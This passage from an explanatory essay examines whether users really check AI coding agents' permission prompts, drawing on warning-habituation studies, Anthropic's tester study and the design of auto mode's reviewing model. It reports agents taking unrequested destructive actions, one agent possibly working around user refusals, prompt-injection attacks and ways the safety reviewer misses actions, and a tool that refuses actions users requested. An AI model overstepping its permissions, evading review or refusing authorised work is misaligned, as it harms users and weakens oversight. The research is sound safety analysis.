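A follow-up with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), added two field experiments and another brain-imaging experiment. It again found that habituation to notifications carried over to warnings, and that it carried over less when the warnings looked different or required a different kind of response. The paper suggests that this carryover can happen even when people know the difference between a notification and a warning.

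An earlier field experiment suggests the same thing on a much larger scale. In *Trained to Accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests, and button labels that made the choice sound voluntary, made people less likely to consent. The more closely the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more people accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell think that years of compulsory licence agreements had trained people to accept anything similar. This is plausible, but they didn't measure habituation, because they varied only the dialog and not how many licence agreements people had seen. The dialog also had no wrong answer, so a higher rate of consent doesn't show that people missed errors.

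### Warnings that people heeded

Habituation can't be the only reason people ignore security warnings, because it would lead them to ignore nearly all of them, and *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found that they don't. The study used anonymised data from Chrome and Firefox on 25.4 million warnings shown during ordinary browsing in May and June 2013. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

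| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a phishing imitation | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't verify the connection (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Malware and phishing warnings were almost never false alarms, so users avoided between 77% and 93% of the flagged pages. Earlier laboratory studies had found that users heeded warnings much less often, but mostly with older warnings and in an artificial setting. In one study, more than 40% of participants said that being in a laboratory had influenced them to click through.

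SSL warnings are often false alarms, because a badly configured website produces the same error as an attack. Users ignored them more often, as we would expect if they were reasoning sensibly about the risk. Chrome users also responded differently to different errors, clicking through 82% of warnings about an untrusted certificate issuer but only 57% of warnings about an expired certificate. If they had dismissed every warning without reading it, these rates wouldn't have differed.

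The 37-point gap between the browsers on SSL warnings is more ambiguous. Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed a warning on every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, someone leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times. She would click through 50% of her warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, although she made the same choices. Chrome's extra warnings may also have worn down users' attention, but Akhawe and Felt could not separate the two effects. They add that Chrome did not let users bypass warnings on some important sites, which could explain up to 15 points of the gap.

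These results are weaker evidence about frequent prompts than they seem. Chrome installations that displayed any malware warnings displayed an average of 2.8 in about five weeks, and the average for SSL warnings was 3.7. Most users therefore had little chance to habituate to either, whereas an agent can produce that many prompts in a minute.

Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues provide clearer evidence of inference in *Your Reputation Precedes You*. Chrome users consistently heeded malware warnings about sites they had never visited, but often ignored them for sites they had. The warning looked the same in both cases, so habituation to its appearance can't explain the difference. Users seem to have trusted their own experience of the site over the browser, which is sensible unless the site has since been hacked.

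Reeder and colleagues (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users at the moment a real warning appeared, asking why they had or hadn't heeded it. Users gave many reasons, which depended on the context, and no single failure, such as habituation, was dominant. The researchers concluded that designers would have to fix a range of smaller misunderstandings.

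How much this counts against habituation depends on whether people can report being habituated. Vance and colleagues argue that they can't because the process is unconscious, and someone who barely looked at a warning may well give a sensible reason afterwards. But many users in the survey gave a reason specific to the situation, and browser data like Akhawe and Felt's show that behavior also varies with the situation. For modern browser warnings, which are rare and mostly well designed, habituation is probably one of several causes.

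### Workload and repetition in clinical alerts

Doctors and nurses see alerts far more often than most people see browser warnings. Their software warns them about drug interactions and reminds them about tests and vaccinations, and studies have found that they override between 49% and 96% of alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared two explanations for this in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. One is overload, in which clinicians have too much to sort through. The other is desensitization (much the same as habituation), in which an alert loses its effect over time.

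The researchers analysed records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013, including about 1.27 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. To test for overload, they measured the amount of work (patients and appointments per year) separately from its complexity (alerts per appointment and how many conditions patients had). About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the alert for the same patient that year.

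The amount of work made no detectable difference, but each additional reminder per appointment reduced clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders by 30%. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats reduced it by another 10%. Drug alerts showed a similar but less certain pattern, partly because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the rate could hardly fall further.

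Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitization by following six newly introduced reminders. If clinicians got used to each reminder, acceptance should have started high and then fallen. Only the reminder for flu vaccinations showed this pattern, and later in the season more patients had probably already been vaccinated. The researchers concluded that their data supported overload, not desensitization.

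That conclusion is stronger for simple tiredness than for habituation. A typical clinician in the study received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. If habituation generalizes to similar-looking alerts, as it did in the Batman experiment, clinicians would already be habituated to a new reminder when they first saw it. Acceptance would then start low and stay flat, which is hard to distinguish from no habituation. Ancker and colleagues say that the large number of alerts may have hidden further effects. They also cite a study of alerts about clinical trials in which the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

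The effect of repeats also has several possible explanations. A repeated alert usually tells the clinician nothing new, so ignoring it may be reasonable. Clinicians overrode 88% of a reminder's repeats for the same patient if they had overridden it the first time, and 52% if they had accepted it. They may have been remembering a considered decision or dismissing the alert from habit. The study doesn't show which, because nobody checked whether each override was correct. It measured acceptance, not the catch rate. It also compared clinicians without assigning them different numbers of alerts, so other differences between them could explain part of the result.

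Interviews suggest that people can stop checking for reasons that have little to do with repetition. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), hospital staff described quickly dismissing alerts that popped up when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. An alert like that could fail the first time someone sees it. One participant reported no fatigue from the alerts in their system because the alerts were so poor that staff didn't rely on them.

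### From warnings to agents

Agents' confirmation prompts have the features that produced habituation in these experiments. They appear much more often than browser warnings, and many look nearly identical. If an agent uses the same kind of box to confirm opening a folder and paying $1,840, habituation to the folder prompts should carry over to the payment prompt. Dialogs from other software may add to this habituation.

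Unlike most warnings, though, an agent's prompts each name a different file, recipient or amount. This variation may protect against habituation less than it seems to. In the app-store experiment, the listed permissions also changed from app to app, but the students' refusal rate still fell when the frame around the permissions stayed the same. If people recognise a prompt by its general appearance, they may never read the line that differs.

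The prompts also concern the user's own task. The students were ranking unfamiliar apps for course credit, while the shop owner is looking at her own invoices and money. She has more reason to read the prompts, and she knows things that help her spot a mistake, such as what the printer usually charges. But she also asked for the work and wants it finished, and denying a prompt delays it. None of these studies measures whether her motive to check is stronger than her wish to finish.

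Under uniform prompting, an agent's prompt appears whenever the agent is about to act, and usually nothing is wrong. This makes agents' prompts more like SSL warnings or clinical reminders than malware warnings, which appear because the browser has found a problem. The low-prevalence effect, complacency and reasonable inference should therefore matter more for agents than they did in the app-store experiment, where more than a third of warnings contained a forbidden request, and should matter still more as agents become more reliable.

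Judging an agent's action can also be harder than judging an app's permissions. The students had a list of four things to refuse. A user who sees a long shell command has to work out what it does and whether it fits what she asked for, and she may fail even if she reads every word. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the volunteers with the conventional prompt judged only 12 actions each, too few to tire most people, and the harmful ones weren't rare, yet they missed more than half of them. It's more likely that a brief description of the next action didn't tell them enough than that they arrived already habituated to similar dialogs.

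A fall in the catch rate during a session, as in Anthropic's experiment, isn't enough to identify the cause. To separate habituation from fatigue, a developer could give some users an hour of other work without prompts, then show half of them the familiar design and half a new one. An overnight break couldn't separate the two, because it gives users a rest from both work and prompts. Tired users should do badly with both designs. If the break helps, and the new design helps further, habituation is the more likely cause. To test for the low-prevalence effect, complacency or inference, the developer would have to plant harmless errors, vary how common they are, and tell some users about the ones they missed.

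## Asking before every action

Uniform prompting produces more prompts than the other two rules, so it should suffer most from habituation. It was still Claude Code's default until August 2026, and Anthropic described that default as "purposefully conservative". There are good arguments for it, but they depend on people reading what they approve.

### The case for asking every time

The other two rules rely on the software to estimate how much harm an action could do or how likely it is to be right before deciding whether to ask. If the software underestimates the harm or overestimates the chance that it is right, the action runs and the user never learns that there was a decision to make. Asking before every action requires neither estimate. If *s* is the share of harmful actions that lead to a prompt and *q* is the catch rate, people stop *s* × *q* of all harmful actions. When the agent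 asks about everything, *s* is 1, so a more selective rule needs a higher *q* to stop as many harmful actions if its *s* is lower.

Software is often wrong about which actions need attention. In 77 of the 290 public reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined, the product's rules for the agent's built-in file tools didn't apply to shell commands. An agent that couldn't delete a file with the built-in tool could delete it from the command line. In 52 reports, a filter checked commands by their text. A filter that blocks "rm", the usual command for deleting files, will miss a line of Python that does the same thing. Someone who approves every command would at least see these commands.

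Automatic review by a second model also makes mistakes. Anthropic reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that its reviewing model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test using deliberately ambiguous requests, found a considerably higher miss rate, largely because some file edits never reached the reviewing model.

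Asking before every action also makes the assistant predictable, because nothing changes until the shop owner clicks. If the assistant asks only before some actions, its silence could mean that it is idle or that it has just done something it rated as safe. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on working. The developer couldn't tell whether it was respecting the refusals or had found a way around them. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 22.4% refuse to give blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time.

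Anthropic concedes that automatic review is "arguably a regression" for people who already approve every action carefully. But in a report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer chains of actions, and that approval of single actions is "already showing strain".

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an idea of how much a person would have to approve. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile length of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. In a sample of about a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, a model judged 0.8% to be irreversible. If those calls are typical, a person asked to approve every action would review about 124 reversible actions for each irreversible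 one.

### A dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

Anthropic tested how people handle this load and published the result in August 2026, when it announced the change of default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

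The testers denied 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that 800 commands were blocked only by the check and 6 were denied only by the tester, so both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester denied it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
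| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers rarely caught the commands that the software check missed. They caught 5% of those 116 commands, compared with 15% of the commands that the check blocked. Asking a person about everything the check allowed would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

The catch rate also fell as sessions went on. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check's block rate didn't change with session length.

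This decline, which has attracted attention because it looks like habituation, explains few of the dangerous approvals. If the testers had kept up their early rate of 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and would still have approved 874. The decline within the session therefore accounts for at most about 36 of the 910 dangerous approvals. Some testers may have arrived already habituated by years of dialog boxes, or by using coding agents at work, in which case repetition did more damage than these figures show.

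### How well the test represents ordinary use

The testers were not working on their own projects, and a command that would wipe a disk is much less frightening on a machine set up for a study than on your own laptop. In the rule e × L × q > c, the loss L was close to zero for the testers, though it would be higher for a developer at work. A tester who understood the command might therefore still have let it through. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and they may have had less reason to hurry than a developer with a deadline. Overall, the setting probably lowered the catch rate, but nobody has measured by how much.

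Other experiments suggest that catch rates can be much higher than 13.6%. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught 45% of unsafe actions with a conventional prompt, and the 34 people who approved every action in Yan's experiment blocked 59.6% of the overreach. But harmful actions made up half of the first study's prompts and more than a third of the second's. Anthropic planted one harmful action per session, which is closer to ordinary use, and a lower catch rate would be expected there from the low-prevalence effect alone. The tasks also differed, as Yan's participants read plain descriptions of everyday actions such as buying travel insurance, while Anthropic's testers read commands.

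However, because each tester saw only one planted command, the test can't show whether any one person's attention declined. The fall from 17% to 5% compares testers who met their command early with others who met it late. That comparison is fair only if testers were assigned to the two groups at random, and Anthropic says only that the swap came "partway through each session". If sessions lasted a fixed time, testers who clicked through prompts without reading them would get through more of them. The group that reached 50 prompts would then contain more careless testers, and its catch rate would be lower even if nobody's attention declined. Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers were in each group, so the 5% could be quite imprecise.

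There is also no figure for how often testers denied harmless commands. Without it, nobody can tell whether the late group had become worse at spotting harmful actions (a lower d′) or more willing to approve commands in general (a higher criterion). Suppose the early group denied 3% of harmless prompts, the rate at which real Claude Code users deny prompts of all kinds. Its 17% catch rate would then give a d′ of about 0.9. If the late group also denied 3% of harmless prompts, its d′ was only about 0.2, and people had more or less stopped reading. But if the late group denied only 0.5% of them, its d′ was still 0.9, and only its criterion had risen. The vendor presumably has the data to settle this.

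Finally, Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product. It chose the commands, and it had designed the check to block irreversible and destructive actions, so the check should do best on "clearly dangerous" commands. This affects the check's 89% catch rate more than the testers' 13.6%. Willison (2026), an independent programmer who writes about these tools, finds it entirely believable that automatic review beats constant approval, but notes that the check still missed 11%. He asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file. Nobody outside the company has repeated the tester study, but the testers' catch rate would have to be several times higher for asking before every action to look like a strong safeguard.

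### Approvals, refusals and opt-outs in Claude Code

In May and June 2026, Anthropic also examined sessions in which people were doing their own work. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent's actions did and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

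This avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages also depend on what gets a session flagged. If the safety systems flag more trivial problems in auto mode, serious problems will make up a smaller share of the flagged sessions there, even if they are equally common in both modes. The comparison does show that some serious unrequested actions went ahead in sessions where a person was supposed to be approving them.

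Users now approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier engineering report, so the share they refuse has roughly halved. Users may have become less careful, but it is equally possible that the models made fewer bad proposals or that the product gained many new users in the meantime. Anthropic reads the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but an approval rate alone can't show that.

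A more interesting comparison is with plans. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval before starting work, users reject 39% of them. These are the same people using the same product, so they are clearly capable of saying no. Several things could explain the gap:

- A plan is written in ordinary language, and a shell command often isn't.
- Plans come up rarely, so users have had less chance to habituate to them.
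- Refusing a plan costs little because the agent hasn't done anything yet.
- Plans may simply be wrong more often. There are many reasonable ways to organise a job, and a user who rejects one may only want a different approach.

The last explanation means that the 39%, like the 3%, can't be read as a catch rate. To compare the two kinds of prompt fairly, someone would have to plant the same error in a plan and in a command and count how many people notice it in each.

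Many users have stopped seeing some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Some of these rules are narrow, but Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything that starts a language interpreter such as Python. The second kind is nearly as permissive as the first, since a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a shell command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with prompts switched off, as noted above.

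These opt-outs lower s, which uniform prompting was supposed to keep high. If harmful actions are spread evenly over sessions and a quarter of sessions have no prompts, s is at most 75%. With the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, people would stop about 10% of harmful actions, and the broad rules would reduce this further. Users who switch prompts off may be working in a sandbox, so the loss in safety could be smaller than the loss in coverage.

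Some users grant permanent permission just to dismiss a prompt. Before a separate experiment, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked its 16 participants about their habits. Three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" to make prompts go away. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates the problem.

### Reviewers of agent-written code

The best evidence about what happens over months comes from a different kind of approval, code review on GitHub, a site where programmers share and develop code. A contributor proposes changes in a pull request, and a reviewer approves it, asks for changes or just comments. Coding agents now submit pull requests too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents, 11,429 reviews in all, over about seven months of 2025.

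They put the reviews in order of the reviewer's experience with agents and divided them into ten equal groups.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that ask for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Comparing each reviewer's earlier reviews with their own later ones shows a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. This is the safer figure, because the last tenth may contain more reviews by the busiest people. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change. The median wait for a review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

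Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. They favour the first, habituation or something like it, because the number of comments fell by 22%. The fall was concentrated among reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points, who left about half a comment less per review. Reviewers whose approval rate did not change commented as much as before. Yu and colleagues argue that if people had merely come to trust the agents, they would have approved more but inspected just as thoroughly.

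That argument is weaker than it looks, because the number of comments depends on how many problems the code has as well as on how hard the reviewer looks. A reviewer who receives better code will approve more of it and comment on it less, with no change in effort. We would therefore expect comments to fall as approval rises under either explanation.

The second explanation is earned trust. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was usually sound, or the code may have improved, since all four main agents received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues try to exclude improvement in several ways. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, but size is a poor measure of quality. Approval followed each reviewer's own experience more closely than the calendar date, which counts against a general improvement in the agents but doesn't exclude an improvement tied to experience.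 A reviewer who also gives the agent its tasks may get better with practice at choosing tasks it can do and describing them, which would improve the code that reviewer sees.

The study also looked at pull requests written by people in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 37.8% of these and 30.7% of the agents'. By June, they approved only 29.1% of the human ones, about ten points below the rate for agents. So reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The pattern is consistent with both habituation to agents' work and improvement in the agents.

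Workload is the third possibility. Reviewers with a growing backlog might leave pull requests from agents until later and then approve them with little scrutiny. The longer waits are consistent with this, but slower reviews were barely more likely to end in approval (a correlation of 0.08), and a backlog should also have made reviewers more lenient with human code. The wait also includes time the reviewer spent asleep or doing something else, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading.

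Measuring code quality would largely settle whether the code improved or reviewers became more lenient. If 28% of the first tenth of pull requests and 42% of the last tenth were fit to merge, perfect reviewers would have produced almost exactly the approval rates in the table. If the share of good code stayed the same, those rates would mean that reviewers had begun approving work they would once have rejected. Yu and colleagues call the lack of a quality measure a crucial limitation. Researchers could measure quality by having new reviewers grade a sample of early and late pull requests without knowing which were which, or by counting how many approved changes were later reverted.

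Even then, the findings would apply only partly to confirmation prompts. A pull request is finished work, and the reviewer can take hours over it and can comment without deciding anything. These reviewers approved fewer than half of the pull requests even at the end, whereas Claude Code users approve nearly every prompt. If reviewers do become less careful in such favourable conditions, people interrupted by prompts during a task probably do too, but the study doesn't establish that the reviewers became less careful.

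### What practitioners say about their own checking

Salerno and colleagues surveyed users because logs can't show why someone clicked. Of the 107 respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default; respondents could choose more than one answer. Separately, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The researchers suspect the real share is higher, since people tend not to notice or admit this.

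One interviewee's account closely matches habituation. The requests had been worrying at first, but "it's asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring". This could also be a reasonable inference, because the interviewee had seen many similar requests turn out fine. Others gave reasons unrelated to getting used to prompts. A developer with three hours to deliver something said they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Another complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of a tool meant to save time. Several paid less attention when the agent was working in a sandbox.

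People also said they pay more attention to riskier requests. Requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges get a more careful check from 76.6% of them, and 63.6% look harder at requests they didn't expect. If they really do this, they should catch dangerous actions much more often than their treatment of routine prompts would suggest, and a 97% approval rate would be less alarming. But Anthropic's testers approved 86% of commands that were clearly dangerous. The testers had less at stake than the practitioners, which may account for some of the difference. The rest could be because people check less carefully than they intend to after many prompts.

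The survey can't resolve this, because it relies on memory and self-description, and its respondents were volunteers from the researchers' contacts and from online communities. Of these respondents, 73% said they fully understood what their agents do, although 62.6% said they sometimes doubt that agents do what they claim.

### When the prompt doesn't show the danger

A person can read every prompt and still approve the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues, reviewing how products ask for approval, found that the commonest prompt, a raw command on a single line, is also among the least informative. The reports of file damage show what this can lead to. User review contributed to 105 of the 290, which came from issue trackers, forums, social media and similar sources between February 2024 and March 2026. Besides the 80 reports of automatic approval, these include 31 in which a prompt appeared but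 didn't tell the user enough. (A few reports belong to both groups.)

A typical uninformative prompt asks for permission to run "python3 setup.py". This is a routine way to install software, but it runs whatever the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a similar danger with a command that builds a program from its source code. If one of the program's components is malicious, the build can read the user's private login key and alter their settings, yet the prompt looks the same as it would for a harmless build. Reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't help, because it doesn't show the harmful code. Willison gives an almost identical example and doubts that automatic review could stop it either.

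The damage was often serious. In 40% of the cases where the reports show whether the user could recover, the loss was permanent. In one case, a user had turned off a code editor's deletion protection so the agent could tidy up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

These reports can't provide a catch rate because people write about disasters, not about the bad commands they denied, so the successes of uniform prompting are missing from the sample. Prompts would not necessarily have prevented the 80 cases in which nobody saw one. At the testers' catch rate, they would have prevented about 11. The reports do show that users who leave prompts on can't always tell from the text what they are agreeing to.

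### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Users who turn prompts off may still supervise the agent. In Anthropic's autonomy study, people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

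Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the agent and stop it when something goes wrong. Similarly, the shop owner would stop initialling every invoice and instead walk over to the desk now and then.

A rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily show that users are catching more errors. It is partly a result of switching prompts off, because users who can no longer deny an action can only object by interrupting. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing context or corrections (32%), but 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped the agent because they had enough help to continue alone. Interrupting can stop an agent halfway through a bad redesign, but it can also come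 too late, such as after the agent has sent an email.

The people with 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting or more skilled from the start. So the study shows that experienced users supervise differently, but not whether they catch more or fewer mistakes.

### Whether fewer prompts would help

People in Anthropic's test caught few dangerous commands, and those who saw one late in a session were even less likely to catch it. This undermines the main argument for uniform prompting, because showing a person every harmful action does little good if they approve six out of seven.

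This evidence isn't enough to show that repetition is the cause. Most of the testers' failures would have occurred even if the catch rate had stayed at its early level, and that early rate could have been low because the stakes were low, dangerous commands were rare or the text was hard to interpret. The later fall could come from habituation, one of the rival explanations in the previous section, or faster clickers reaching the later prompts. Yu and colleagues' reviewers could have been responding to better code. The practitioners who admit they became less careful mention familiarity, but also deadlines and sandboxes.

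The choice between selective and uniform prompting depends on why the catch rate falls from 17% to 5% late in a session. If the number of prompts causes the fall, an agent that asked about far fewer actions, so that no user ever answered 50 prompts in a session, would keep the rate near 17%. It would then need to ask about only about 30% of harmful actions to stop more of them late in a session than uniform prompting does, because 30% of 17% is slightly more than 5%. But if the late group did badly because it contained more careless people, asking less often wouldn't make them careful. An agent that asked about 30% of harmful actions would then stop only 1.5% of them. It would save the user some clicking, but to match the 5% that uniform prompting stops, it would have to ask about every harmful action.

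## Asking only when the stakes are high

With stakes-graded prompting, an agent asks less often by skipping confirmation for actions that would do little damage if they were wrong. The method is only as good as the software's estimate of that damage.

### Estimating damage before an action runs

Designers estimate stakes from some or all of five properties, and the shop owner's assistant could encounter all five in an ordinary week.

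| Property | Lower stakes | Higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Rename a file | Permanently delete a folder |
| Number of records or people affected | Email one customer | Email all 3,000 customers |
| Money | Refund $12 | Pay $1,840 |
| Sensitivity of the data | Share the opening hours | Share customers' home addresses |
| Effects outside the user's environment | Edit a draft on her computer | Publish it on the shop's website |

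Money is the easiest to judge because the amount is usually in the request. Reversibility is harder. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for calling an action fully reversible: a complete record of the earlier state must exist, the agent or the person it acts for must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and nobody outside may have seen the change or acted on it. A post on the shop owner's website fails the third condition once customers have read it, even though she can delete it.

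The number of processes or jobs an action affects matters because an agent can repeat a routine action very quickly. Killing one process is ordinary maintenance, but Anthropic describes a session in which Claude tried to kill processes in about 2,000 pods (groups of programs on a shared cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.

To check the last two properties, the software must identify what belongs to the user. By default, Claude Code's automatic reviewer trusts only the code repository the user is working in. Users can add their own web domains, storage and internal services, and the reviewer treats everything else as external.

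A designer then has to combine the properties. Waghmare and Sufi rate an action by its worst effect, so an edit that also emails a stranger counts as irreversible. Anthropic graded past sessions for harm on a single scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

### Why the tool's name isn't enough

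The command "find" searches for files, so a designer might let it run without asking. These three versions differ by one word or in word order.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `find invoices -name "*.tmp"` | Lists the temporary files in the invoices folder |
| `find invoices -name "*.tmp" -delete` | Deletes the temporary files |
| `find invoices -delete -name "*.tmp"` | Deletes the whole folder |

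The third deletes everything because "find" works through its instructions from left to right and reaches "delete" before it has narrowed the search.

Waghmare and Sufi rate each tool by the worst thing it can do, then use rules to lower the rating for particular forms of the command known to be safer. If an argument is missing or unfamiliar, the original rating stays, and an unrated tool gets the highest rating. Checking for dangerous words would be less safe because, for example, a database query that begins with SELECT normally just reads data but can call a function that changes something.

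Tool developers can also label their own tools. The Model Context Protocol has labels for tools that only read, tools that are destructive and tools that reach the outside world. Under the protocol, software shouldn't trust labels from an unknown source. Waghmare and Sufi turned these labels into reversibility ratings for 481 tools, and the results differed from their own ratings for 118 of them. For 61 of those, the difference determined whether the user would see a prompt, and 20 of the 61 would have run without one under the developer's labels.

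### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi's full registry rates 536 tools on 20 servers.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state can come back | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 |
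| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | 115 |

The tested software asks the user about classes R2 to R4, which cover about a third of the tools. It also tracks the session. Fetching a web page is normally R0, but once the agent has read some data, the software raises a fetch to R4 unless the destination is on an approved list, because the requested address could leak that data.

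The researchers tested this rule on 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from two public benchmarks. In 949 of the runs, someone had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find. The other 1,209 were benign. The attack succeeded in 47 of the 949 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of those successes to a particular action.

| The agent asks about | Attack actions that lead to a prompt | Prompts in benign runs |
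|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions only | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Any action that changes something | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Classes R2 to R4, with session tracking | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The reversibility rule caught 11 more attacks with nine more prompts, but all 11 depend on the rule about web pages. When the researchers treated a fetch as ordinary reading, the reversibility rule covered 18 of the 29, the same number as the simpler rule of asking before any change. The gain came from tracking what the agent had already read, and the five classes added nothing to coverage here.

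The reversibility rule would have asked about 22% of the calls in benign runs, whereas uniform prompting would have asked about all of them. Still, only 119 of the 770 benign runs that originally succeeded would have had no prompts. Asking only about high-severity actions would produce 43% fewer prompts than the reversibility rule, but the user's catch rate would have to be more than three times as high to stop as many of the 29 attacks. Nobody answered these prompts, so the replay measures s, the share of harmful actions that lead to a prompt, but not q, the catch rate.

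### Irreversible actions that the user wants

Many irreversible actions are exactly what the user asked for. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tested a program that refuses actions it considers too hard to undo. Before each call that would change something, the program looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse it, and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores w, the confidence of the person who wrote the rule. A partial remedy scores

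w × (1 − loss),

where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee. Irreversible actions score 0. The weakest step sets the score for the whole sequence, and the program refuses anything below 0.80. If the rule's author is certain that a customer can cancel a booking (w = 1) but sets the loss from the fee at 0.3, the booking scores 0.7 and doesn't go ahead.

The researchers tried this with six models on simulated customer-service tasks. On airline tasks, four models completed more work correctly, raising their average reward by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On retail tasks, five of the six did worse, and one fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Kang and colleagues describe the retail tasks as dominated by what the user wants. A customer who asks for an exchange isn't helped by a program that refuses because exchanges are hard to reverse. Asking instead of refusing would avoid that failure,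 but the customer would have to confirm something they had just requested. A good stakes rule therefore also needs to account for what the user has authorised.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode assesses both how much damage an action could do and whether the user authorised it. It sorts actions into three tiers, which Anthropic describes in its engineering report.

The first tier covers actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. These run immediately. Very broad rules, such as one that permits any Python program, stop applying in auto mode. The second tier covers edits to files inside the project folder, which also run immediately because the user can review and undo them through version control, which keeps earlier versions. The third tier covers everything else, including shell commands,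 web requests, outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. A reviewing model decides whether to allow these actions.

The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the reviewer into approving something. It also removes the tool results, because they may contain an attacker's instructions. Without those results, though, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up.

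The reviewer then compares the action with more than twenty block rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, running untrusted code, and skipping review or interfering with other people's work. Next it applies a short list of exceptions, and finally it considers what the user has authorised. It reads requests narrowly, so "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

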